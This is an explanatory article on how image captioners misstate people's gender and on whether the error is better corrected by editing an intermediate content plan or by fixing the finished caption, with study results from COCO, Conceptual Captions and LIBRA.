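# Correcting gender errors in captions before or after the text is generated

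## How captions get gender wrong, and where they can be corrected

Image captioning software automatically describes pictures in words, both to label photo collections and to describe images to people who cannot see them. English captions usually mention any person in view, often with a gendered word such as "man", "girl" or "her", and that word is sometimes wrong. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) gives visually impaired users as an example of a sensitive case. The harm is greatest for these users because they cannot check the word against the photograph.

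Suppose a model captions a photograph of someone on a park bench as "a man sitting on a bench". The person may be a woman, or may be so far away, with their back to the camera, that no viewer could tell. Some captioning systems first produce a plan, a short intermediate text such as a list of content words, and a person or a program can change "man" in that plan before the system writes the sentence. Other remedies are to correct the finished sentence or to alter the model so that it makes the error less often. How well each remedy works depends on where the wrong word comes from.

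### One word at a time

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studies a captioner that is small by present standards, but the mechanism is easy to see in it. One neural network turns the photograph into a set of numbers summarising its content. A second network starts from those numbers and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system outputs a word, feeds it back in as input, computes new probabilities, and repeats until it reaches an end marker. In symbols, each step computes p(wₜ | w₀, …, wₜ₋₁, I), the probability of word t given the words so far and the image I. Today's vision-language models, which join an image network to a large language model, also produce their text piece by piece.

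For the bench photograph, the probabilities after "a" might be 0.5 for "man", 0.3 for "woman" and 0.2 for "person". The system outputs "man", which becomes part of the input for every later word. The system predicts the gender word as it does any other word, without a separate step to establish the person's gender, so anything in the picture that helps to predict the word can raise or lower its probability.

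The model learns to use a person's surroundings as evidence of gender during training. It is trained on photographs with human captions, and its score improves when it assigns a higher probability to the word the human used. If most of the snowboarders in the collection are men, a snowboard is useful evidence for "man", and often easier to detect than a face under goggles. Burns and colleagues used part of COCO, a large public collection with five human captions per photograph. In that part, photographs of men outnumber photographs of women by roughly three to one.

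The model then exaggerates the associations it has learned. Among human captions that mentioned a person with a motorcycle, 40% used a male word, compared with 81% of the model's captions. For umbrellas, the share using a female word rose from 40% in the human captions to 64% in the model's. In kitchen scenes, the model's captions mentioned only 59 women for every 100 men, compared with about 95 in the human captions, even though kitchens are stereotypically associated with women. The model's general lean towards "man" probably outweighed any effect of the kitchen.

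Burns and colleagues blanked out one small square of a picture at a time and recorded which square's removal most reduced the probability of the correct gender word. For the ordinary captioner, that square lay on the person in 43% of cases, compared with 21% for a square picked at random. When it lay elsewhere, it was more often on an umbrella, a suitcase or a bench if the word was "woman", and more often on a truck, a couch or a pizza if the word was "man". The bench in the running example can therefore affect which gender word the captioner chooses.

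Hiding the person in a photograph makes the surroundings influence the caption's gender word more. Nair and colleagues masked progressively larger parts of the people in COCO photographs and captioned the images with a model called BLIP. They measured how much objects influenced the gender word beyond what human captions would show, on a scale from −100 to 100. The score rose from 10 for intact photographs to 33 when a box covered the whole person.

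Their measure also separates two directions of influence. A knife in the picture can make the word "woman" more likely, and a woman in the picture can make "knife" more likely. If the person's gender has already affected which objects the caption mentions, changing "woman" to "person" afterwards leaves those objects in place.

### Wrong gender and unsupported gender

Gender misattribution here means either of two caption errors. A caption can give the wrong gender, such as "man" for a person on a bench who is visibly a woman. It can also state a gender that the available evidence does not support, for example when the person is too far away to tell.

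The first error affected women far more often than men in a 2018 study by Burns and colleagues. Their ordinary captioner used a male word for 34% of the photographs of women and a female word for 4% of the photographs of men. The paper also prints captions from four versions of the model for a single photograph. One version produced "a man sitting on a bench", and the other three produced "a woman sitting on a bench".

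The second error is harder to catch, because an unsupported guess can turn out to be true. Burns and colleagues exposed it by painting over the people in the test photographs with the picture's average colour, leaving only their outlines. The ordinary captioner still produced more than three captions with a man for every one with a woman. It learned to guess from the people who wrote the COCO captions, who also stated genders they could not have seen, for instance by calling a fully covered snowboarder a man. A model that copies them scores well in training. Newer models also guess. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BioPro*, show a skateboarder whose gender human labellers had marked as unsure, but whom the widely used model LLaVA-1.5 describes as "a young man".

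The two errors need different corrections. When a caption calls a visible woman a man, the informative correction is "woman." The only suitable correction for the distant figure is "person." The caption is "a man sitting on a bench" in both cases, so nobody can choose the right correction from the text alone.

Always writing "person" would remove both errors, but it would also remove every correct gender word. In the 2018 results, the ordinary captioner named the right gender in 75% of the photographs of men and the wrong one in 4%, so the rule would delete about eighteen correct words for each error it removed. For women, with 46% right and 34% wrong, the ratio is much closer to even. More than half of the words for people in the human-written COCO training captions are gendered, which gives some idea of how much information would be lost. Lin and colleagues therefore set three conditions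 for a good correction. Where gender is unclear, the probability of any gender word should fall to about zero. Where it is evident, the probability of the right gender word should stay the same. In every case, the correction should barely change the rest of the caption's content, such as objects and actions. This is a sensible target, but someone still has to decide in which photographs gender is clear, because they aren't already sorted that way.

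Nobody asked the people in the COCO photographs how they identify. The labels record what onlookers wrote about each person's outward appearance, nearly always as one of two genders, so "correct" in the figures means agreement with those onlookers.

### Where a correction can act

With a plan in the middle, the path from photograph to caption looks like this:

```
photograph ─────────► plan ─────────► sentence
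                 man, sit, bench      "a man sitting on a bench"
    ▲                   ▲                   ▲
change the model    edit the plan     correct the finished text
```

Changing the model affects both how it reads the photograph and how it turns content into words. Plan editing happens between those two steps. It replaces "man" with "person" in the plan, for example, and the system then writes a sentence around the new word. In one such design, the plan is a skeleton, a sequence of dictionary-form nouns and verbs predicted from the image. Post-hoc correction starts from the complete sentence. Its simplest form is a word-substitution filter, which replaces listed words and changes nothing else.

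Most captioning systems go directly from image to sentence without making a plan, so editing a plan first requires building a system that makes one. Lin and colleagues divide fixes that don't change a trained model's weights into three groups: changes to the prompt, changes to the model's internal representations, and corrections to the output. Plan editing doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups.

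Editing the plan corrects the wrong word before it affects the rest of the sentence. But if the generator receives the image as well as the edited plan, the information that led to "man" can still reach the caption, as "his" or "boy" later on. Gender information that bypasses the edit in this way is called leakage.

### Gender in grammar

In English, the bench caption needs only one change. "A man sitting on a bench" becomes "a woman sitting on a bench", and the article and verb stay the same. Many languages require more changes because they have grammatical gender, which sorts nouns into classes such as masculine and feminine that need not match anyone's actual gender. Words also change form to mark gender, number, case or tense (inflection), and articles, adjectives, participles or verbs must match the noun they go with (agreement). In Spanish, *un hombre sentado en un banco* becomes *una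 mujer sentada en un banco*. The noun, its article (*un*, *una*) and the participle (*sentado*, *sentada*) all change, but the second *un* stays because it goes with *banco* (bench), a masculine noun. The neutral version, *una persona sentada en un banco*, takes feminine forms even when the person is a man, because *persona* is a feminine noun. A filter that swapped only the noun would produce *un persona sentado*, which is ungrammatical.

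### Counting errors

Three measures are enough for most comparisons, and Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, define all of them.

The error rate for men is the share of photographs of men whose captions give the wrong gender, and the error rate for women is defined the same way. A caption that mentions both genders also counts as an error if the photograph shows only one person. The gap is the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, in percentage points, so it is negative when the error rate is higher for women. The reveal rate is the share of captions that mention a gender.

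If a model captions 100 photographs of women on benches and writes "woman" in 80 captions, "man" in 5 and "person" in 15, its error rate is 5% and its reveal rate is 85%. The 15 neutral captions count as correct because "person" is true of everyone in the photographs. Burns and colleagues also score neutral words this way, because a cautious model should do better than one that guesses when gender is not obvious. But a model that always wrote "person" would have an error rate of zero and a gap of zero, and only its reveal rate of zero would show that it never stated gender.

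Burns and colleagues add a stricter test that penalizes writing "person" in every caption. They count how many of the five human captions for a photograph mention gender. If the number is above a chosen threshold, the expected answer is "man" or "woman", and "person" counts as a mistake. Below the threshold, "person" is the expected answer.

### Where current models stand

Xiang and colleagues tested six open-weight vision-language models, most with about eight billion parameters. They later added example captions to the prompt, but the figures below are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no examples. For captioning, they gave each model a photograph of one person and an instruction to describe it in one sentence. The photographs came from COCO (1,065 of men and 1,065 of women) and Densely Captioned Images, or DCI (119 of each). For the pronoun test, they gave each model a picture of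 someone at work and a phrase to continue, such as "The doctor and", then compared the probabilities of "his" and "her". Some of these pictures showed the worker with an object, such as a stethoscope, and others with a second person, such as a patient.

| Model | Captioning gap, COCO | Captioning gap, DCI | Pronoun gap, object | Pronoun gap, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −0.94 | 0.84 | −2.90 | −8.89 |
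| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.09 | 0.84 | −27.54 | −45.36 |
| Idefics3 | −1.69 | −1.68 | −1.45 | −8.10 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.09 | 0.00 | 13.04 | 35.91 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.00 | −0.84 | −4.35 | −3.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.19 | −0.84 | 2.90 | 3.64 |

In captioning, every gap between women and men is below two points. On DCI, a single photograph accounts for a gap of 0.84 points. The widest gap on COCO, for Idefics3, comes from 19 mistakes about women and one about men. This is a very large improvement on the 2018 captioner, which mislabeled 34% of women as men, although the newer test uses easier pictures.

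The test is easier because the researchers kept only photographs whose gender label was clear and matched the human captions, and excluded those labeled "unsure". The captioning scores therefore show how often a model gets a person's gender wrong, but not how often it states a gender that the picture doesn't support, so a model could call every distant figure on a bench a man without losing a point.

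Reveal rates also affect how to interpret these gaps. Only 21% of Phi-3.5-vision's COCO captions mention a gender, which accounts for much of its tiny gap in error rates. InternVL3.5 has identical error rates for men and women, but it mentions gender in 60% of its captions of women and 49% of its captions of men.

The pronoun test does not offer a neutral option like "person", and two models do badly on it. When the picture included a second person, MiniCPM favoured the wrong pronoun for 46% of the women and under 1% of the men, while Phi-3.5-vision did so for 42% of the men and 6% of the women. The lack of a neutral option seems to explain much of Phi's error. It cannot fully explain MiniCPM's, because that model mentions gender in 91% of its COCO captions and is almost always right. The workplace scenes and the unusual task of finishing a phrase probably also contribute.

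English captions can usually describe a person without specifying gender. In Spanish, a participle has to end in *-o* or *-a*, and that ending marks the person's gender unless the sentence is built around a noun like *persona*. Captioning in such a language may therefore resemble the pronoun test more than the low English captioning scores suggest.

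## The case for editing the plan first

Chandu, Sharma and colleagues made the case for editing the plan in *Denoising Large-Scale Image Captioning from Alt-text Data using Content Selection Models* (2020), while working on the poor quality of captions collected from the web. Their captioner predicts a skeleton before writing the sentence, and they pointed out that people can also correct gender in the skeleton. In a revised version, published at a computational linguistics conference in 2022, they call correction at this stage "more robust compared to caption post-processing, especially for highly inflected languages".

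### Content and wording

Describing anything involves choosing what to say and how to say it. Older text generation software handled these as separate steps. Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019) illustrate this in *Step-by-Step* with two facts, that John was born in London and that John works for IBM. A program can put the facts in one sentence or two, start with either fact, and begin each fact with either of the names in it. That gives 12 structures before the program chooses a verb. Neural networks usually do both steps at once. They write fluently, but they also omit, repeat and invent facts.

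Moryossef and colleagues separated planning from writing again. A conventional program arranged the facts into a plan that contained each one exactly once, and a neural translation system turned the plan into sentences. The text was as fluent as that of purely neural systems and more faithful to the facts.

A captioner has no list of facts to start from, so it has to predict the plan from the photograph and can get it wrong. But people can read the plan. In summarisation, *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (2022) describes how a user can trace an error in a summary back to the plan behind it. *Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) puts such plans on a web page where users edit them to change the summary. In a plan like "man, sit, bench", anyone who can see the photograph can find the doubtful word.

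The main argument for editing the skeleton is that the generator has not yet chosen the words that must agree with the noun. A skeleton contains only dictionary forms, so "man" appears without an article or ending. If someone changed it to "person" in the Spanish bench caption's skeleton, the generator could choose the article and participle to fit *persona*, whereas correcting the finished sentence would mean changing three words. The skeleton is also in English, so the person correcting it does not need to know Spanish.

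Experiments outside captioning give this some support. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained models to plan a summary by listing its people, places and other entities before writing it. They then removed invented entities from the plan and had the model write from the shortened version. Both automatic measures and human judges rated the summaries as more faithful to the source than those of the best earlier systems. This was probably an easier edit than changing a gender, though, because little in a source article would lead a model to bring back an invented name, while a photograph may still contain whatever led the model to choose "man".

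### Where the skeletons come from

Chandu and colleagues trained their system on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million web images. Its captions come from alt text, which website authors attach to pictures for people who cannot see them. Alt text often reflects why a picture is on the page, so a photograph of a house may be labeled "house for sale" rather than "front view of a house". A captioner trained on such text learns to add details that are not visible in the image.

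Nobody had marked which words in these captions described the picture, so the researchers used nouns and verbs as an approximation. They labelled every word with its part of speech and dictionary form using a Google language tool, then kept the nouns and verbs that occurred at least 50 times. This left a vocabulary of about 5,000 words.

Under this rule, the skeleton includes "man" and "woman" because they are nouns, but leaves out "his" and "her". An editor therefore can't change a pronoun in the skeleton and has to rely on the generator to choose one that fits the corrected noun. The paper does not discuss this consequence.

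The researchers also tried skeletons made of nouns alone, or of only the two most distinctive nouns and verbs in each caption. As a control, they replaced the skeleton with a whole caption from an ordinary captioner to test whether a second pass would help without any selection of words.

*Skeleton Key* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2017) had already split captioning into two steps. One network wrote a bare sentence with the main objects and their relations, and another added descriptive words to each object. That skeleton is already in English, with fixed word order and verb forms. Chandu and colleagues use a skeleton that is little more than a list of concepts, so it can also serve other languages.

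### From photograph to skeleton to caption

In stage one, a network receives the photograph as 17 sets of numbers, one for the whole image and 16 for regions that an object detector picked out. It then predicts the skeleton one word at a time, as an ordinary captioner predicts a sentence.

A simpler method scores every word in the vocabulary separately and keeps the best eight. It found more of the words in the reference skeletons than the word-by-word method did (41%, compared with 24%), but a larger share of its words were wrong. It also tended to produce sets such as "person, man, singer", whose words all fit the picture but rarely belong in one caption. Human raters preferred the captions built from word-by-word skeletons by about nine percentage points.

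The word-by-word method has a drawback for gender correction. Once the network has predicted "man", that word affects which skeleton words it chooses next. The influence of gender on objects that Nair and colleagues measured in captions could therefore affect the skeleton before anyone edits it.

In stage two, a network receives both the photograph and the skeleton and writes the caption. Chandu and colleagues tried three ways of feeding in the skeleton:

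- SkeEncoding gives the skeleton to the encoder, the part of the network that processes the input. The numbers for each image region can draw on the skeleton words, but the words cannot draw on the image. The decoder, which produces the text, then writes the caption from the combined result.
- SkeDecoding has no separate first stage. One decoder writes the skeleton and carries straight on to the caption, so every word of the caption can draw on the whole skeleton.
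- SkeAE combines the two. The encoder receives the skeleton from stage one, and the decoder writes a skeleton out again before it writes the caption.

The caption depends heavily on the skeleton in this design. When the researchers replaced the predicted skeleton with the reference caption's skeleton, the CIDEr score rose from 0.99 to 4.62. CIDEr measures how much a caption's words and phrases overlap with those of a reference. Some of the increase was automatic because the generator had received the reference's nouns and verbs, but it did use them. With the predicted skeleton and no photograph, the score was still 0.91.

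Skeletons also affect caption length. Two-word skeletons most often led to four-word captions, and five-word skeletons to captions of eight to ten words. But the generator does not use every word in the skeleton. Given "peace, harbour, heaven" and a picture of a village, it wrote "the peace of the glorious landscape". Chandu and colleagues interpret this as the generator keeping the words that are consistent with the image. This is useful when the skeleton contains a mistake, but it also means the generator may drop a word that a person has just corrected.

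### One English skeleton for six languages

The researchers used Google's translation service to translate the English captions into French, Italian, German, Spanish and Hindi, and trained a captioner on the results, but they kept the skeletons in English. A Spanish training example therefore consists of a photograph, the nouns and verbs of its English caption, and a machine translation of that caption. From millions of these examples, stage two learns to write Spanish sentences from English skeletons. The method needs no new captions by Spanish speakers and no tool for analysing Spanish grammar.

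In one published example, stage one predicted the skeleton "tulip field" for an image of a field of flowers. The English caption is "pink tulips in a field", and the German one, *ein Feld von rosa Tulpen*, means nearly the same. Without a skeleton, the captioner wrote "spring is in the air" in both languages. Even with the skeleton, the Italian caption was wrong. It reads *genere biologico in un campo*, "biological genus in a field".

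Machine translation introduces its own errors. In one Hindi training caption, "the fall colors" that a woman is gazing at was mistranslated as colours that are falling. Translation can also introduce gender errors. When an English caption leaves a person's gender unstated and the target language has to mark it, the translation service assigns one, and stage two learns from those assignments. Editing the English skeleton cannot undo what the generator has learned from them.

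*μPLAN* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that plans can carry content between languages. Its system summarises an English article in Czech, German or French. It first lists the important entities under their standard, uninflected names in both languages, taken from a public database, and then writes the summary from the list and the article. Native speakers compared 100 summaries per language with those of a similar system that made no plan. They usually saw no difference, but they favoured the planned summary more often for accuracy (13% to 7%) and informativeness (20% to 12%). The systems were level on coherence, which included grammar. So an uninflected plan need not harm the grammar of the final text, even in a language as heavily inflected as Czech. Nobody edited the plans in this comparison.

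### Are the captions any good?

Plan editing is useful only if the system that allows it also writes decent captions. Chandu and colleagues had human raters compare its captions with those of an ordinary captioner trained on the same data without skeletons. Three raters judged each of 1,000 photographs from a separate collection, and a system won a photograph if at least two preferred its caption. In English, SkeEncoding won 39.3% of the photographs and lost 28.3%, a net gain of 11 points. SkeAE had a net gain of 6.7 points, and SkeDecoding had almost none. The control that used a whole caption as its skeleton did about a point worse than the ordinary captioner, so the improvement seems to come from selecting content words and not from the second pass.

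The table gives results for the two variants with a separate first stage. "Gain" is the percentage of photographs won minus the percentage lost.

| Language | CIDEr, no skeleton | CIDEr, SkeEncoding | CIDEr, SkeAE | Gain, SkeEncoding | Gain, SkeAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| French | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| Italian | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | +4.8 | +1.2 |
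| German | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | −3.9 | −0.3 |
| Hindi | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | +3.9 | +4.5 |

According to the paper's appendix, SkeAE produced the headline result for other languages, gains in four out of five. SkeEncoding, the best variant in English, gained in three and lost in two. Most of these differences are also too small to be strong evidence. With 1,000 photographs, chance can move a gain by about five points in either direction. The English gains are larger than that, the Hindi gains are slightly smaller, and the French and German gains could easily be noise.

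Chandu and colleagues suggest that dialect explains the loss in Spanish, because the translated captions lean towards Latin American usage and the raters came from Spain. This is not very convincing, since the captioner without skeletons was trained on the same translations. SkeAE's loss of 0.3 points hardly needs an explanation.

The automatic scores are flat or slightly lower in every language. The researchers reasonably give them little weight, because CIDEr measures resemblance to the reference captions, which here are the same kind of messy alt text that the skeletons are meant to clean up. A caption that describes the house loses points if the reference reads "house for sale".

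Raters also graded each caption on its own. For SkeEncoding in English, the paper reports a gain of 2.81 points in captions rated good, but its columns show a loss of the same size, from 66.47% for the ordinary captioner to 63.66% for SkeEncoding. The columns may be swapped. SkeAE's results have no such discrepancy, and its share of good captions rose from 51.6% to 56.7%.

The English captions probably improved because they described more of what was in the picture. Chandu and colleagues used a classifier to compare SkeAE's captions with the ordinary captioner's. SkeAE produced more captions about visible content (640 versus 605) and fewer that told a story behind the picture, such as "fifth anniversary" (108 versus 129). On this evidence, an editable plan does not reduce caption quality and may improve it.

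### The gender test

The evidence on gender takes up one paragraph of the paper. Using SkeAE, the researchers had a program replace every "man" in the skeletons with "person", then generated captions for the same 1,000 photographs. The ordinary captioner had used "man" in 13 English captions. The skeleton model with edited skeletons used it in 7, a reduction of 46%. In Hindi, *ādmī* ("man") fell from 10 captions to 3, a reduction of 70%, with the neutral *vyakti* ("person") in its place. The skeletons were in English for both languages.

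Thirteen is a very low number to start from, and the training data may be part of the reason. Google prepared Conceptual Captions by replacing names with general terms. An example in Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* replaces the name of the former Miss World Priyanka Chopra with "actor". *Conceptual 12M* (2021) records the same change for Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart. The general terms that Google kept also include "person". Because this text describes a great many people without gender, a captioner trained on it may use "man" much less often than one trained on COCO. The number of test photographs that show people would matter as well, but the paper does not give it.

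The result is an encouraging demonstration. Changing one word in an English skeleton seems to have changed captions in two languages, and the program that made the edit did not need to handle Hindi. But several captions still used the original word, probably because the generator still had the photograph. The test is also much too small and too loosely designed to support the claim about post-processing.

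The biggest gap is that the researchers did not try any post-processing. A word-substitution filter that changed "man" to "person" in the finished captions would have cut the English count from 13 to zero, and an equivalent filter would have cut the Hindi count to zero. The crudest form of post-hoc correction would therefore have beaten plan editing on the only measure in the test. Such filters supposedly leave ungrammatical sentences, but nobody rated the edited captions for grammar or fluency.

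Correcting a finished caption should be harder in Hindi, because adjectives and many verb forms agree with nouns in gender. But *ādmī* (man) and *vyakti* (person) both take masculine agreement, so swapping one for the other normally leaves every other word correct. This edit therefore avoids the difficulty that supposedly makes it better to edit the plan.

The two counts also come from different systems, "before" from the ordinary captioner and "after" from the skeleton model with edited skeletons. Neither count shows how often the skeleton model uses "man" without edits. If it used the word in 8 captions, the edit removed it from only one; if it used the word in 20, the edit removed it from 13. Either is possible, since the skeleton model's captions differ from the ordinary captioner's in other ways.

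No one checked who was in the photographs, either. Some of the 13 captions may have described people who were visibly men, in which case the edit deleted correct information. The program applied one rule to every skeleton, with no human editor to decide where "man" was wrong, so the 46% is a reduction in the use of that word, not in gender misattribution. Because the figure counts only "man", a caption that switched to "boy" or kept "his" would count as a success, and a caption that called a man "woman" would not be counted.

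Even if we take the counts at face value, they leave the true rates very uncertain. If each of the 13 English captions had the same chance of losing the word, independently of the others, six losses would give a 95% binomial interval of about 19% to 75%. For Hindi, seven out of ten gives about 35% to 93%. These ranges overlap so much that the test offers no good reason to think the edit works better in Hindi than in English.

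These intervals favor the test because they assume the 7 remaining English captions were among the original 13. With two different systems, the word could have disappeared from all 13 and turned up in 7 others. If we treat the totals as separate counts, two systems that use the word equally often would produce a gap as wide as 13 to 7 by chance about one time in four, and a gap as wide as 10 to 3 about one time in eleven. A paired comparison might be more precise because both systems captioned the same photographs, but the paper reports only totals, not which captions changed.

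Chandu and colleagues discuss all this qualitatively and leave comparisons with other controllable captioners to later work. They claim that plan editing is more robust than post-processing, but their experiment does not measure this. Measuring it would require running the same skeleton model with and without the edit, applying a filter to the unedited captions, and having raters judge both gender and grammar. Spanish would be a better language for this than Hindi, because *hombre* is masculine and *persona* is feminine.

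## The case for correcting the finished caption

A word-substitution filter is easy to add to any captioning system because it needs only the finished captions. More elaborate correctors may also need the photograph, but none needs the captioner's weights, training data or plan, so they work even on a commercial service that returns only a sentence. *ProCap* (2026), a paper on video captioning, describes such correctors as plug-ins that can fit any captioner without retraining it. One of them, ReFrame, runs an object detector on the picture, then adds missing objects to the caption or removes objects that are not in the picture.

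Post-hoc correction also works on the exact words the reader will see, so there is no later writing step where leakage could add a "his". A person or a program can recheck the corrected caption and hold it back if something is still wrong.

A filter takes almost no computing time, but correctors that search for errors and then rewrite the text need three to five model calls in a row for each caption, according to *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026).

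### Replacing listed words

Microsoft's Image Analysis service writes one-sentence captions, which PowerPoint, Word and the Edge browser use as alt text. In its *Overview* of this use, Microsoft warns that captions occasionally label a man "woman" or a grown woman "girl", and says that gender-neutral captions eliminate some of these errors. Customers can request gender-neutral captions with a setting that is off by default. According to Microsoft, the setting replaces "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" with "person". The version of the service that has this setting writes captions only in English.

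In *Bug for gender neutral caption*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, a user called mm reported that the switch changes nouns but not pronouns, and gave the output "a person with her eyes closed". That caption still reveals the person's gender as plainly as the original did. This is one user's report, and Microsoft's documentation does not describe how the switch works. Microsoft introduced it in March 2023 as a choice about whether to enable "probabilistic gender inference", which could mean a change inside the model. The leftover "her" makes a filter on the finished caption more likely, since a model that had inferred no gender would be unlikely to produce that word.

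A longer list would catch the pronoun, but pronouns are hard to replace even in English. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) includes a language-model prompt for neutralising every gendered noun, pronoun and name in a sentence. Its examples replace "boy" and "girl" with "child", which keeps the age that Microsoft's "person" loses, and "her" with "them". A filter that applied the second replacement literally would produce "a person with them eyes closed", because "her" can be a possessive, like "his", as well as an object, like "him". Verbs may also have to change, as when "she waits" becomes "they wait". A language model can usually handle both problems, but a filter needs extra rules.

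Microsoft also suggests checking captions before release and accepting only those above a chosen confidence level. It recommends a threshold of 0.4 for the older version of the service. This check can hold back poor captions in general, but it is poorly suited to catching gender errors because the score covers the whole caption. Microsoft's sample output for the newer version is "a man pointing at a screen", with a confidence of about 0.49, and a reader can't tell from that number how much of the doubt is about "man" and how much is about "screen".

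Microsoft will shut the service down on 25 September 2028 and has told customers to plan their move by 25 September 2026. For captioning, it recommends GPT models or Content Understanding, a managed service for analysing images and documents. The migration guide does not mention neutral captions, so customers who use the switch will probably have to ask for them in a prompt or write their own filter.

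### Adding gender after the sentence

A more informative design first generates a caption without gender, then adds gender using a separate program that examines the person. Bhargava (2019) built such a system for COCO photographs in a master's thesis, *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*.

Bhargava first replaced the gendered words in COCO's training captions, changing "man" and "woman" to "person", "boy" and "girl" to "youngster", and "his" and "her" to "its". A captioner trained on this text learned to write neutral sentences. A second network then received a crop of the person that excluded most of the surroundings, and classified the person as male, female or indeterminate. Finally, a set of rules put the answer into the sentence. For a single person, the rules changed "person" to "man" or "woman", or left it unchanged if the answer was indeterminate.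 For two people, they used the two largest figures in the photograph. For a group, they used a gendered plural only if all the figures considered, up to six, had the same label.

This arrangement is only partly post-hoc, because it uses a specially trained captioner. Its advantage is that a bench, motorcycle or kitchen in the image is unlikely to influence the gender word. Anyone who wants a different standard of evidence, such as a visible face, can also replace the classifier and keep the captioner.

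Bhargava compared the classifier with an ordinary captioner on about 1,000 test photographs that each showed one person. The classifier was right for 83.3% of the women, compared with 66.3% for the captioner. For men, the figures were almost identical, at 85.6% and 85.5%. The thesis's full counts distinguish wrong genders from neutral answers. With the classifier, the share of women labelled male fell from about 25% to 12%, while the share of men labelled female rose from about 5% to 6%.

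The classifier did much worse when gender was unclear. Bhargava treated a person as indeterminate if at least four of the five human captions used neutral words. The classifier matched that label in only 47.3% of these cases, compared with 44.1% for the captioner, and assigned a gender in the rest. The training data had far fewer indeterminate examples (2,819, compared with 14,620 men and 7,243 women), and some labels were doubtful. Looking only at the person therefore helped much more with wrong genders than with unsupported ones. The test was also somewhat easier than real use, because human annotators had already marked where each person was. A working system would have to find the person itself and would sometimes choose the wrong one.

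The completed captions had a slightly lower CIDEr score than the ordinary captioner's on COCO's full test set (0.893 against 0.902). Bhargava then selected 182 photographs that went against the training data's associations, such as those of women with snowboards and men knitting. On these, CIDEr rose from 0.768 to 0.842 for the women and from 0.705 to 0.827 for the men. Part of the drop on the full set may come from the human captions used for scoring, which contain the same associations as the training data.

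Bhargava also compared the neutral captioner, which was trained without gender, with the ordinary captioner after a filter had replaced its gendered words. On the full test set, the two scored about the same (0.915 and 0.910, measured against neutral versions of the human captions). On the unusual photographs, the neutral captioner did better, scoring 0.913 to 0.853 for women and 0.862 to 0.733 for men.

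The likely reason is that "man" had already influenced the ordinary captioner's later words. In the training captions, the phrase "a man in a" appeared 2,658 times, and the next word was "suit" 433 times. Bhargava found captions mentioning a man in a suit and tie for photographs that contained neither. A filter changes such a caption to "a person in a suit and tie" but leaves the clothing error in place. The filter also produced "a person is taking a picture of itself in the mirror" because it used "it" as the neutral pronoun.

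### A rewriter that sees the photograph

A corrector needs access to the photograph and the ability to change the whole sentence to repair both the gender word and the words that came with it. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) presents a corrector of this kind, LIBRA, which takes a photograph and a caption from any captioner and writes a new caption.

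Training a rewriter requires pairs of bad and good captions. Hirota and colleagues took good captions from COCO and corrupted them in two ways to make the bad ones.

The first was gender swapping. The researchers trained a classifier to guess a person's gender from a caption with the gender words hidden. They kept the captions it guessed wrong, such as one describing a woman wearing a tie, and swapped the gender word. That caption then calls the woman a man, which fits the other words in the sentence and is the mistake a biased captioner would make.

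The second method changed the other words. The researchers hid 15% of a caption's words, but never the gender words, and had a language model called T5 fill the gaps without seeing the photograph. T5 tends to choose words that often appear with the gender mentioned. The researchers kept a new version only if it made the gender easier to guess. If y is the original caption, y′ the new one and g the gender they mention, the condition was

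p(g | y′ with gender words hidden) − p(g | y with gender words hidden) > 0.2

The classifier also had to predict g correctly from the new version. For example, when T5 changed a woman's "dress" to "suit", the filter discarded the caption because the change weakened the stereotype.

The final training set had 114,568 spoiled captions. T5 altered all of them, and half then had a gender swap. LIBRA learned to recover the original human caption from the photograph and the spoiled version.

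A rewriter trained this way could learn to copy most of its input and ignore the photograph. To discourage this, the researchers hid 20% of the input words, both in training and in use, so that LIBRA had to use the photograph to fill the gaps. Hiding words lowered the rate of wrong genders by at most 0.6 percentage points compared with a version that saw every word. It had a larger effect on stereotyped wording, which it reduced for eight of the nine captioners tested.

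Hirota and colleagues ran LIBRA on captions for 10,780 COCO photographs. The table lists the captioners in order of their original error rate. The stereotype score measures how much easier it is to guess gender from a captioner's captions than from human ones when the gender words are hidden. A negative score means gender is harder to guess from the captioner's captions.

| Captioner | Wrong gender, before (%) | Wrong gender, after (%) | Stereotype score, before | Stereotype score, after |
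|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 23.6 | 5.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| FC | 10.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 | −0.2 |
| SAT | 9.1 | 3.9 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Transformer | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| UpDn | 5.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| ClipCap | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 | −1.5 |
| Att2in | 5.4 | 4.6 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| GRIT | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| OSCAR | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

LIBRA reduced stereotyped wording for all nine captioners and wrong genders for seven of them, which strongly supports the claim that one corrector can work for many systems. It also outperformed a method from Burns and colleagues that changes the model. On a version of NIC with extra training, their method lowered the rate of wrong genders from 14.6% to 7.8% but raised the stereotype score from 1.4 to 6.8. LIBRA lowered them to 5.1% and 0.4.

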